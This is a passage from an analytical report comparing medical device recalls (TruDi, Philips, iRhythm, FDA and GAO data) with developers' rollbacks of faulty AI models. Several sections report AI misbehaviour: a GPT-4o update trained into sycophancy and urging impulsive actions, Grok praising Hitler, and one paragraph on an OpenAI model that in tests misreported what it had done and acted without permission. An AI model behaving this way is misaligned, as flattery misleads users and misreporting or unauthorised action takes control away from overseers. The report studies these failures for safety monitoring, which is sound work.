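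The developer of a hosted AI model is better placed to notice a failure than the maker of a program that runs on hospital computers, because the developer handles every request and can compare thousands of answers from the old and new versions, subject to its privacy rules. But it usually lacks confirmed diagnoses, so it can see that a new version gives different advice about chest pain without knowing which patients had heart attacks.

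### How often recalled devices had reports

If faults came to light mainly through reports, most recalled devices should have some. Ren and colleagues looked for each of their 903 devices in MAUDE and in a collection of field safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers issue these notices to tell the public about a corrective action, and regulators publish them on their websites.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Devices recalled | Share recalled |
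|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 3% |

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. Firms had recalled half of the devices that appeared in both.

The top row does not establish that reports and notices came before recalls, because Ren and colleagues recorded only whether a device had a report or notice, without using its date. Some reports may have followed the recall, since a public warning can prompt clinicians to report a problem they had dismissed. A European notice may be the same corrective action as the American recall. Widely used devices also tend to collect more reports, notices and recalls. With only 16 devices in the row, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters.

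The bottom row has a different weakness, because Ren and colleagues searched by manufacturer and device name and could have missed reports filed under another trade name or a previous owner. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by matching devices to reports through FDA submission numbers. They found no report for 26 of their 40 recalled devices (65 percent). In the data from Ren and colleagues, 29 of 43 recalled devices (67 percent) had no report in MAUDE. Matching by submission number can also fail, such as when a report lacks one, but the two results are so close that mismatched names are unlikely to account for most of the devices without reports.

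Firms probably learn of many faults in ways that leave no public report. An engineer may find a bug while working on the next version, or a hospital may complain about something too minor to be reportable. Some recalls involve no incident, as when Siemens removed brain-imaging applications that lacked clearance. So a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is working well.

Even a vague report may be worth following up. Firms had recalled nine of the 18 devices that had a report or notice coded "insufficient information". After adjustment for other features, these devices had about three times the recall rate of the rest, although the credible interval (0.9 to 12.9) includes no difference.

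### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System, the main subject of the Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News, is the hardest case to interpret. TruDi shows a surgeon where the tip of an instrument is inside a patient's head by placing an icon on a scan taken before the operation. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had been selling the system for about three years when the company added machine learning to it in 2021. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

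Before the change, the FDA had received eight reports on TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100. These reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case cerebrospinal fluid leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull.

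Two patients operated on by the same surgeon had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, one in 2022 and one in 2023, and both sued in Texas. Acclarent had paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees over the previous decade or so, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. One of the lawsuits alleges that the company aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Both cases were still under way in February 2026.

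The rise from eight reports to 100 may have causes other than the AI. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year over about three years to 25 a year over about four. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change, but Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. The FDA also warns that it sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and a manufacturer or hospital may report more diligently after a serious injury or a lawsuit.

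The software also went through several versions. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (October 2020) covers version 2.1.1, and the March 2022 edition covers version 2.3. The FDA cleared version 3 in July 2023. To blame the AI, an investigator would need to know which version was running in each operation and which of its features the surgeon had used.

Faulty instruments are another possible explanation. In November 2021, about a month after Acclarent promoted the AI features on Twitter, it recalled 1,543 suction instruments because of incorrect calibration, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments*, a copy of FDA data. The system could show a miscalibrated instrument in the wrong place even if the software worked correctly. Acclarent had recalled three lots of suction instruments over a similar problem in March 2019, before TruDi had any AI (*RecallCheck's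 TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle, (01) 10705031245891*).

The way TruDi works also gives some reason to doubt that the AI caused the location errors. The 510(k) summary for version 3, hosted by Innolitics, describes how the system finds the tip of an instrument. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip, and the system calculates the position from that current. Version 2 used the same technology. The summary lists software additions in version 3 for editing the outlines of anatomical structures and displaying the path in three dimensions. On this description, the system finds the tip separately from planning the path. The AI could still be at fault, since a mislabelled structure could mislead a surgeon even when the tip position is correct.

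The evidence against the software in general is better. In September 2023, Acclarent began a recall of 141 units after finding that version 2.3.1 could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists cerebrospinal fluid leak and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences, and gives the cause as "Software Design Change". Acclarent asked customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had version 2.3.2, which in model deployment terms is a restriction followed by a forward fix.

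So a change to TruDi's software produced location errors, at least with one type of instrument. There is no record of whether that change had anything to do with AI. The recall also doesn't obviously explain the two strokes, which followed operations with a sinus balloon. The lawsuits may yet reveal the version histories and internal tests that could settle the matter. The public evidence doesn't prove either the claim that AI made TruDi more dangerous or Integra's denial.

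Developers of hosted models can avoid much of this uncertainty by logging which version answered each request and how many requests each version handled, so that they can compare a rise in complaints with any rise in use. They would also need to record changes to the system prompt, filters and router, or they could blame new weights for a fault that one of those changes caused.

### What recall entries leave out about detection

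The FDA's entry for the TruDi recall has fields for the reason, the cause, the firm's action and the quantity sold, but none for who found the fault. A surgeon may have complained that the curette was not where the screen showed it, or an engineer may have caught the error in a test. The reason given for the 2019 recall begins "The firm became aware", which fits either case. RecallCheck's copies mark both suction-instrument recalls as "Firm initiated", but the firm could have started them after a hospital gave the first warning.

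Anyone designing a similar system for AI models would benefit from knowing who notices faults in medical devices. A model developer should put its money into testing and monitoring if manufacturers' own tests catch most faults, but into making complaints easy to file and hiring people to read them if most warnings come from clinicians and patients. The FDA could find out by adding one field to its recall entries, with options for the firm, a clinician, a patient or an inspector.

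## How long it takes to get from fault to recall

A device can be faulty for years before its users hear about it. The fault may be there at launch or arrive with a later update. Somebody then has to notice it, the firm has to decide to act, and the firm's letter has to reach users. After that, the FDA classifies the recall by hazard, the firm finishes the correction or removal, and the FDA closes the case. Good public statistics cover the steps after a recall begins, but almost none cover detection and the decision to act, when people are relying on a faulty device without knowing it. The best evidence on those two steps comes from individual cases. Records are unusually detailed for two heart-monitoring services, one run by Philips and the other by iRhythm.

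### From authorisation to recall

Half of the recalled AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied were recalled within 458 days of authorisation, or about 15 months. For the middle half of the devices, the time ranged from 263 to 1,092 days. These figures measure how long a device had been authorised when the firm recalled it, not how long the firm took to respond to a fault. Suppose a company gets clearance for a chest X-ray program in January 2022, introduces a fault with an update in January 2023, and recalls the program that April. The study would record 15 months, although the fault lasted three. If the fault had been there since launch, the delay would be the full 15 months.

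The median is also probably too low. The study ended in August 2024, so a device cleared in 2023 could count toward it only if its manufacturer recalled it fairly quickly.

Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls they studied, or 43.4 percent, came within 12 months of clearance. They describe this as "approximately double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices". The comparison is about the timing of recalls, and doesn't mean that AI devices have twice as many. For example, 100 AI devices might have 10 recalls, four of them in the first year, while 100 other devices have 20 recalls, also with four in the first year. The AI devices would then have double the share of early recalls (40 percent against 20 percent) but half as many recalls overall.

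Part of the doubling may be due to the age of the devices. The comparison figure comes from Dubin and colleagues' study of devices from 2008 to 2017, and older devices have had more time to be recalled late. In Lee and colleagues' survival analysis, which allows for age, an estimated 3.4 percent of AI devices had a recall within one year, 6.5 percent within three and 8.2 percent within five. About two-fifths of the five-year risk therefore falls in the first year. It is less clear whether that is unusual for new devices.

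An early recall can also be a good sign, because a firm does better to find a fault present at launch in three months than in three years. Neither study can distinguish quick detection from poor testing.

### From the start of a recall to its end

The fullest source on the later steps is *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It covers 3,934 recalls of all kinds of medical device that began between October 2019 and September 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96 percent of them and the FDA in nearly all the rest. A problem that a hospital or patient noticed first is presumably counted as identified by the manufacturer, as it is in individual recall entries.

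A firm that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must report the action to the FDA within 10 working days of starting it. The FDA then classifies the recall. The average time from the start of a Class I recall to its classification fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024. For Class III recalls, it fell from 81 business days in 2021 to 33 in 2024.

Closing a recall takes far longer. The table gives average times in business days (about 250 per year). The middle column is the difference between the other two.

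| Recall class | Start of recall to closure by the FDA | Start of recall to completion by the firm | Completion to closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | 632 | 369 | 263 |
| Class II | 479 | 210 | 269 |
| Class III | 396 | 148 | 248 |

The average Class I recall was open for about two and a half years, and the firm took about a year and a half of that to finish its work. For Class II recalls, which make up 88 percent of the total, more than half of the open period came after the firm had finished. These averages leave out the 2,526 recalls that the FDA had not yet closed, many of which will be slow, so the true times are probably longer.

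FDA policy is to close a recall within three months of its completion. GAO found that 74 percent of closures missed this target, compared with 51 percent in an earlier audit of recalls from 2005 to 2009. The recent count was lenient because GAO treated three months as 90 business days, which is more than four calendar months. FDA officials blamed a staff shortage and said closing recalls was on the "back burner". The agency had started hiring three more people for recall work, but a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped it from filling the posts.

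An open recall may therefore concern a device that the firm repaired long ago. Trade associations told the auditors that this confuses patients, who might avoid a useful device because its recall still looks unresolved. But because of the same staff shortage, FDA officials often don't read firms' progress reports or check in person that customers have acted. Some open recalls may involve devices that nobody has repaired, and the FDA may not know which.

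Lee and colleagues report that 108 of their 182 AI recalls (59.3 percent) were unresolved when their study ended, and that 20 had been open for more than three years. In the audit, 64 percent of recalls were still open, counting the few that firms had completed but the FDA had not closed. The periods and counting methods differ, but these figures give no sign that AI recalls stay open longer than others.

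The FDA has tried to speed up its warnings to the public. MedTech Dive reported that months could pass between a company's letter to its customers and the agency's own notice. In November 2024 the FDA began piloting "early alerts", which announce a potentially high-risk correction or removal before the agency has decided whether it is legally a recall. In one example from the audit, the alert came three business days after the manufacturer started to act. The pilot covered five fields, including cardiovascular devices, and produced 17 alerts (Moura, 2025, *FDA accelerates medical device safety alerts to reach public within days*). On 29 September 2025 the FDA extended the alerts to all devices.

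The FDA's *What is an Early Alert?* describes the aim of these alerts as reducing the time between the agency's "initial awareness" of a problem and its public notice. An alert cannot shorten the months or years before the FDA learns of the fault.

The developer of a hosted model has an advantage in the later steps. It can replace a faulty version on its own servers, without waiting for thousands of hospitals to install a patch, and it can show a warning to every user. A repair that takes a device firm a year might take the developer an afternoon. Detecting the fault and deciding what to do could still take as long as they do for a device firm. Philips had much the same advantage when its heart-monitoring service failed.

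### The Philips heart-monitoring service

Some patients with a suspected heart rhythm problem wear a small monitor at home. In the Philips service, the monitor sends recordings of the heart's electrical activity, called electrocardiograms (ECGs), to a program called the Monitoring Service Application. The program picks out possible abnormal rhythms, and a cardiology technician reviews them. If an event is serious enough, the service notifies the doctor who ordered the monitoring.

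From July 2022 to July 2024, the program ran with a step called Secondary Analysis switched off, so some events that the algorithm had flagged never reached a technician. *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, the FDA's public notice, lists the kinds of event that should have gone to doctors and did not, including atrial fibrillation, pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal.

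| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The first affected events go unreviewed |
| July 2024 | The last affected events go unreviewed |
| 20 November 2024 | The recall begins, according to MedTech Dive |
| 18 December 2024 | The recall begins, according to the FDA's database, and letters go to customers |
| 23 December 2024 | The FDA posts its database entry |
| 13 January 2025 | Philips confirms that the FDA has put the recall in Class I |
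| April 2026 | The FDA's database still lists the recall as open |

The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. The notice does not establish how many of these patients would have done better if a technician had seen their recordings.

MedTech Dive took its start date of 20 November from the FDA's recall database, but the current entry, the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024), gives 18 December. The FDA updates these entries, so it may have corrected the date after the article came out. Alternatively, Philips may have formally opened the recall in November and needed four weeks to prepare the letters. If so, doctors were unaware during those weeks of a problem that the company had already decided to correct.

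Nobody has published the date on which Philips found the fault. Philips (2025) wrote that it had "proactively identified" the problem while "acting fast on post market surveillance signals". The last affected events date from July 2024, which suggests that somebody switched the step back on in that month. But a routine change may have restored the step by accident, and the company may have worked out what had happened only later.

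On either account, detecting the fault probably took the most time. The fault lasted two years, and the letters went out about five months after it ended. But if people at Philips knew about the missing step well before July 2024, the time was spent deciding what to do. The FDA classified the recall less than four weeks after the letters went out, which is faster than its average.

A fairly simple daily check might have caught the fault much sooner. The service received every event and had a record of which ones it had sent to technicians, so comparing the two counts could have shown a drop in July 2022. The FDA does not give the share of events that were misrouted, so it is unclear whether the drop would have been large enough to notice.

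#### Repairing two years of reports

The database entry lists a quantity of about 130,000, presumably patients or prescriptions, among 41,282 customers, and only one copy of the software. Philips ran the program centrally, as a developer runs a hosted model, and said the recall did not involve a software update. Restoring the missing step protected new patients but did not help those whose doctors had already received incomplete reports.

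For those patients, Philips offered to process the old recordings again. A doctor logs on to a website, finds a list of affected patients, and chooses to have all, some or none of the recordings reprocessed. Philips then produces a report of what has changed or a notice that nothing has. If the new analysis finds an urgent event, the event appears in this report, but the practice does not get the usual urgent notification.

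Philips does not contact patients about the fault, and the FDA notice leaves that to their doctors. The earliest affected patients had their monitoring 29 months before the letters went out. Some will have changed doctors since then, and if their former doctor ignores the letter, they may never learn of the fault. The recall was still open 16 months later, perhaps partly because tens of thousands of customers had to respond.

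A developer that rolls back a chatbot would face the same problem on a larger scale. Restoring the old version improves new answers, but the bad ones remain in people's documents, code and medical decisions. Philips could reprocess its recordings because it had kept them. Deleting conversations quickly is good for privacy, but it may leave a developer unable to tell which users received a harmful answer.

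#### Why the FDA calls it a use error

The FDA's database lists the cause of the recall as "Use error". The label is strange because the doctors using the service could not see the fault. It may refer to whoever configured the program, since the staff who run a monitoring service also use its software. The label may still change while the recall is open, but for now anyone who sorts recalls by cause would group this one with errors such as a patient testing blood with an expired strip.

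It is also unclear whether the program counts as an AI-enabled device. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list has no entry for it or its maker, the Philips subsidiary Braemar, among decisions from June 2019 to September 2025. There may be an older entry, because RegDataLab's *Braemar Manufacturing, LLC* shows clearances from 2016 and 2018. The FDA's notice mentions an algorithm but doesn't specify whether it is machine-learned. The case is still useful because the fault was in how the service handled the algorithm's output, and it would have done the same damage with any algorithm.

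### The iRhythm Zio AT

The Zio AT is on the FDA's list, under a clearance dated 23 August 2019. It is a patch that records a patient's ECG continuously and sends certain events to a monitoring centre while the patient is still wearing it. The patient reports some of these events by pressing a button, and the device detects the others itself. Software called ZEUS, which has its own entries on the list, supports the analysis.

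FDA investigators inspected iRhythm's site in Cypress, California, from 25 July to 12 August 2022. The FDA's resulting warning letter, *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), describes two faults that kept heart recordings from the people who needed to see them.

One fault was that when a patient's registration was incomplete, the patch still collected data, but nobody could read them. The company had known about this since at least 2017. The investigators confirmed 39 examples, and the blocked data included abnormal rhythms that required a call to a physician.

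The other was a limit on transmissions: a patch could send 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After that, further events of that type stayed on the device until the end of the wearing period. The company had assumed that patients would rarely reach the limit, but they reached it more often than expected. Neither doctors nor patients had instructions that explained the limit. The company had been getting complaints about it since at least 2019, including reports of two deaths.

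| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 or earlier | iRhythm knows that incomplete registration blocks patients' data |
| 2019 or earlier | Complaints about the transmission limit reach the company |
| 25 October 2021 | The company learns of two patients who died while using the Zio AT |
| 25 July to 12 August 2022 | The FDA inspects the company |
| 1 September 2022 | The recall begins, according to the warning letter |
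| 24 September 2022 | The FDA receives the report on one of the deaths |
| 28 September 2022 | The recall begins, according to the FDA's recall data |
| 5 October 2022 | The company reports the correction to the FDA |
| 3 December 2022 | The FDA receives the report on the other death |
| 25 May 2023 | The FDA sends the warning letter |
| 6 June 2023 | The FDA publishes the letter |

Deciding to act took by far the most time. The company knew about the registration fault for at least four years and eight months before it started the recall, and about the transmission limit for at least two years and eight months. The recall started 20 days after the inspectors left, or 47 days if the later start date is right.

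iRhythm had an explanation for both problems. It told the FDA that the transmission limit was a "design limitation", and that it needed complete registrations to meet requirements related to Medicare billing. On this view nothing was broken, so there was nothing to correct. The FDA replied that a limit which patients reach more often than the design allows for is a defect, and that a monitor whose data nobody can read is not doing its job. The FDA has the better of this argument, at least on the limit, because the company's own procedures called for prompt attention to systemic or critical problems and listed bad trends in complaints as grounds for a formal investigation. Developers of AI models also publish lists of known limitations, and the same thing could happen to them if they treat an entry on the list as a reason to stop counting how often the problem occurs.

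#### What the recall changed

RegDataLab's *Z-0183-2023*, a copy of the FDA's recall data, describes a Class II recall of 1,443 units that covers both faults. It lists the products as a reference manual and an information pamphlet. The correction was to tell people about the registration problem and the limit, and the entry mentions no change to the software.

The choice of start date matters more here than in the Philips case. The company reported the correction on 5 October, which is well within the 10 working days a firm has to report if the count starts on 28 September, but took 23 working days if it starts on 1 September. The warning letter links the September recall only to the registration fault, so the company may have started with that fault and added the transmission limit at the end of the month.

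The recall data also list the action as voluntary and initiated by the firm. That is legally correct, but a researcher who saw only this entry would not learn that FDA inspectors had been in the building three weeks earlier. Recalls like this one could make firms look better at policing themselves than they are.

#### Late death reports and wrong sums

iRhythm should have reported the two deaths to the FDA within 30 days of hearing about them. One report took 334 days and the other 404. A third report, on a patient who fainted and went to hospital with ventricular tachycardia, took 150 days.

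After the inspection, iRhythm went back through 999,328 complaints from March 2019 to August 2022 and submitted 13 reports. The FDA thought it had still missed at least two. Part of the difficulty was that the monitoring system generated many tickets automatically, and staff did not treat them as complaints. A company with nearly a million records can hold evidence of a serious fault for years without anyone piecing it together. That doesn't excuse the delay over registration, which iRhythm knew about.

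In the letter, the FDA also criticises the company's health hazard evaluations, which estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from a fault. In the evaluation of the registration fault, iRhythm miscalculated the probability of an injury and rated the risk "Low", when the correct figure would have made it "Medium". Another evaluation used a table of probabilities that did not match the company's own procedure. The FDA has blacked out the numbers, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The company also skipped a required evaluation after it found that some reused devices still held data from an earlier patient.

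iRhythm seems to have carried out the faulty evaluations in response to the inspection. If so, they do not explain the years of inaction before it. They could have affected what happened afterward, though, because the company used them to decide whether to take action on products already in use.

The public was the last to learn how long the company had known about the two faults. The recall entry, which has a report date of 16 November 2022, describes the faults but doesn't include that history. *iRhythm cited for unapproved claims, MDR and QSR issues* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the company disclosed the existence of the warning letter to investors on 30 May 2023, and that the FDA released the text a week later, nine months after the recall began.

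#### Deadlines for deciding

Better monitoring might have shortened the Philips case by more than a year. It would have done little for iRhythm's registration fault, which the company already knew about. The deadlines in US device rules did not help in iRhythm's case either. The 30-day limit applies to reports of individual events, and the 10-day limit starts only when a firm has begun a correction or removal, so it does not apply if the firm never decides to act.

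A model developer could close this gap by requiring, for example, a written decision within two weeks of the first credible report of a serious fault, even if the decision is to leave the model in service. This would record who chose to wait and when, though it would not guarantee a good decision. In iRhythm's case, nobody had to make the choice to wait openly until the inspectors came.

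## What has happened when developers pulled back a deployed model

Developers of frontier models have usually pulled back a faulty deployment within days or weeks of the fault reaching users, whereas Philips and iRhythm took years. In most of the documented cases, people outside the company complained before the company understood what was wrong. Both patterns are based on only seven episodes between April 2025 and June 2026, and much of the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts of their mistakes.

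Comparing these episodes with device recalls requires the same facts about each: what failed, who noticed, how long the developer took to act after the fault reached users, what it did, who made the decision, and what it published.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' mental health. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at about 500 million.

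The fault arose in training. OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

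Most pre-release tests gave no warning. Offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The only hint came from expert testers, who chat with each new version to judge how it behaves. Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off, but nobody named sycophancy.

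OpenAI trusted good metrics over its testers' doubts, and now calls that the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had pushed the model towards flattery. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to get good ratings from them. The testers' doubts, though vague, did not depend on whether users had enjoyed the conversation.

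OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced improvements in "intelligence and personality", and a user on X pushed back less than ten minutes later, according to a report from The Verge copied by TechYes. OpenAI watched the feedback for two days, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, starting with free users. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid destabilising the service. Altman posted on Tuesday that free users already had the old version and that he hoped paid users would have it later that day. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces the post.

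The first remedy came about three days after the rollout began, and the full rollback finished after about five. Restoring the old version took only one of those five days.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even without firm numbers, to test for sycophancy, and to give better notice of small updates. Its list of improvements included nothing for people who had already acted on the flattering answers. Philips offered to reprocess old heart recordings, but to offer a similar remedy, OpenAI would have had to work out which of several hundred million users had received bad advice rather than just flattery.

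In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) describes tests in which the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission. No customer had used the model, so this was closer to a stock recovery than a recall. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI had tests for the behaviour that worried it and did not have to weigh a tester's hunch against a favourable score.

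### The bugs behind Claude's bad answers in 2025

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain of poor or inconsistent answers. The problem looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes it to three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the models, not in the model weights.

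The oldest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a much larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work between servers made the error more common, and it peaked at 16 percent on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a user could get bad answers for a whole conversation. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one misrouted message.

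A second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that run on Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code.

The third bug was the hardest to find. To write text, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the server picks from the likely ones. Anthropic's servers used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related symptom, which also hid the compiler fault. They removed the workaround in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details,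 such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. It rolled back the faulty server configuration on 2 September, after eight days. To address the compiler bug, it rolled back Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had not managed to reproduce the fault in that model.

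Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), puts both the start and end of the third bug a day later, a minor difference. The more important discrepancy is over the routing error, which Anthropic declared resolved on 9 September. According to McAllister, the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September, so some customers may have had misrouted requests after Anthropic told them the problem was over.

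#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a fault that corrupts an occasional token may barely change its benchmark score. The company also did not run its quality evaluations continuously on the live service, which it has since promised to do. A test that reaches a correctly configured server won't reveal that other requests are going to misconfigured ones.

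Privacy rules made the bugs harder to trace. Engineers could not freely read users' conversations, especially unreported ones, so they often lacked the examples they needed. The reports they had were contradictory because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change to the servers. Anthropic had no reliable way to match complaints to recent changes, although it knew when it had made each change.

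Misrouting peaked at 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own servers, but at only 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock service, which also offers Claude. A simple comparison of answers from the two services might have pointed to Anthropic's servers fairly early.

This is much the same fault as the one in the Philips heart-monitoring service. In both cases the algorithm worked, but the system around it sent data to the wrong place. Philips' fault lasted two years and Anthropic's lasted a month, most likely because Claude's users could see bad answers, whereas doctors could not see reports that never arrived.

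### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another decline to three changes in the company's coding products.

| Change | Reached users | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model thinks | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
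| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users why, but they soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a clearer menu for changing the setting, but most people stayed with the default. After more complaints, the company restored the higher setting. A device firm that corrects a product by sending out a new warning label is also betting that people will read it and change what they do.

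The second change was meant to save money by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear it again at every later step. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of testing. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, who were not all using the same version as the public.

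The third change was an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3 percent drop.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations after the 2025 bugs, but they did not prevent the later faults. A test of the model alone would miss these faults because they were in the product built on top of it, whereas the earlier ones were in the servers that run the models. Anthropic has now promised to run a wide range of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use the public version.

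Customers did much of the detecting. *Mystery solved* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files and more than 234,000 tool calls. Counting across many cases in this way is difficult for medical devices because reports cover individual patients. Few customers have the skill or the records for such an analysis. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible, and it reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April as compensation.

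### Grok's offensive posts and its image editor

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded fastest, after an especially obvious failure. Its chatbot Grok answers posts on X, Musk's social network. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update changed how Grok handled those posts, and by the next day Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation.

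The update had restored discarded instructions for Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human in an engaging way. When the post was extremist, Grok's reply was too. xAI found the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and testing what changed.

xAI disabled the chatbot's replies on X after the update had been live for 16 hours. The company says it "observed" the bad responses on the morning of 8 July, which leaves open whether staff spotted them or users raised the alarm. Grok's replies were public, and X users had been the first to notice two earlier problems with its instructions that year.

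Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and therefore easy to manipulate. Late on 11 July, xAI blamed the discarded instructions instead. The company had switched off the replies before it settled on an explanation. This was sensible because losing a chatbot on a social network for a few days did users very little harm. xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

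The next problem with Grok took much longer to address. From late 2025, people used it to make child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual images of real people in little clothing, according to Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*. The image tool did what users asked, and its limits were too weak. No one has reported that a faulty update caused the problem.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). Around the same time, X reportedly stopped non-paying users from editing photos of real people. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By the morning of 15 January, X had announced that nobody could use the Grok account to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. Tech Digest's *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts* notes that the announcement came hours after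 California authorities disclosed their own investigation. X has not said that regulators forced the change, but the timing strongly suggests that they influenced it.

The restriction had gaps. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation 'remains ongoing' as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, the ban on editing applied worldwide, but X blocked users from generating new images of real people in underwear or bikinis only where such images are illegal. Paying subscribers kept the other image tools. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says the changes reportedly did not cover the separate Grok assistant on X, and that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on 15 January. TechSpot (2026) mentions reports that the restriction was easy to get around.

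A developer that switches off one feature instead of withdrawing the whole model has to find every way people can reach that feature. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" and kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

### What the removal of GPT-4o cost its users

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Companies that build on OpenAI's models normally get notice before a model is removed, but Eastgate Software says ChatGPT users received none. The removal was a planned retirement, not a response to a fault, but it is still the best-documented example of what happens to people when a model they rely on suddenly disappears.

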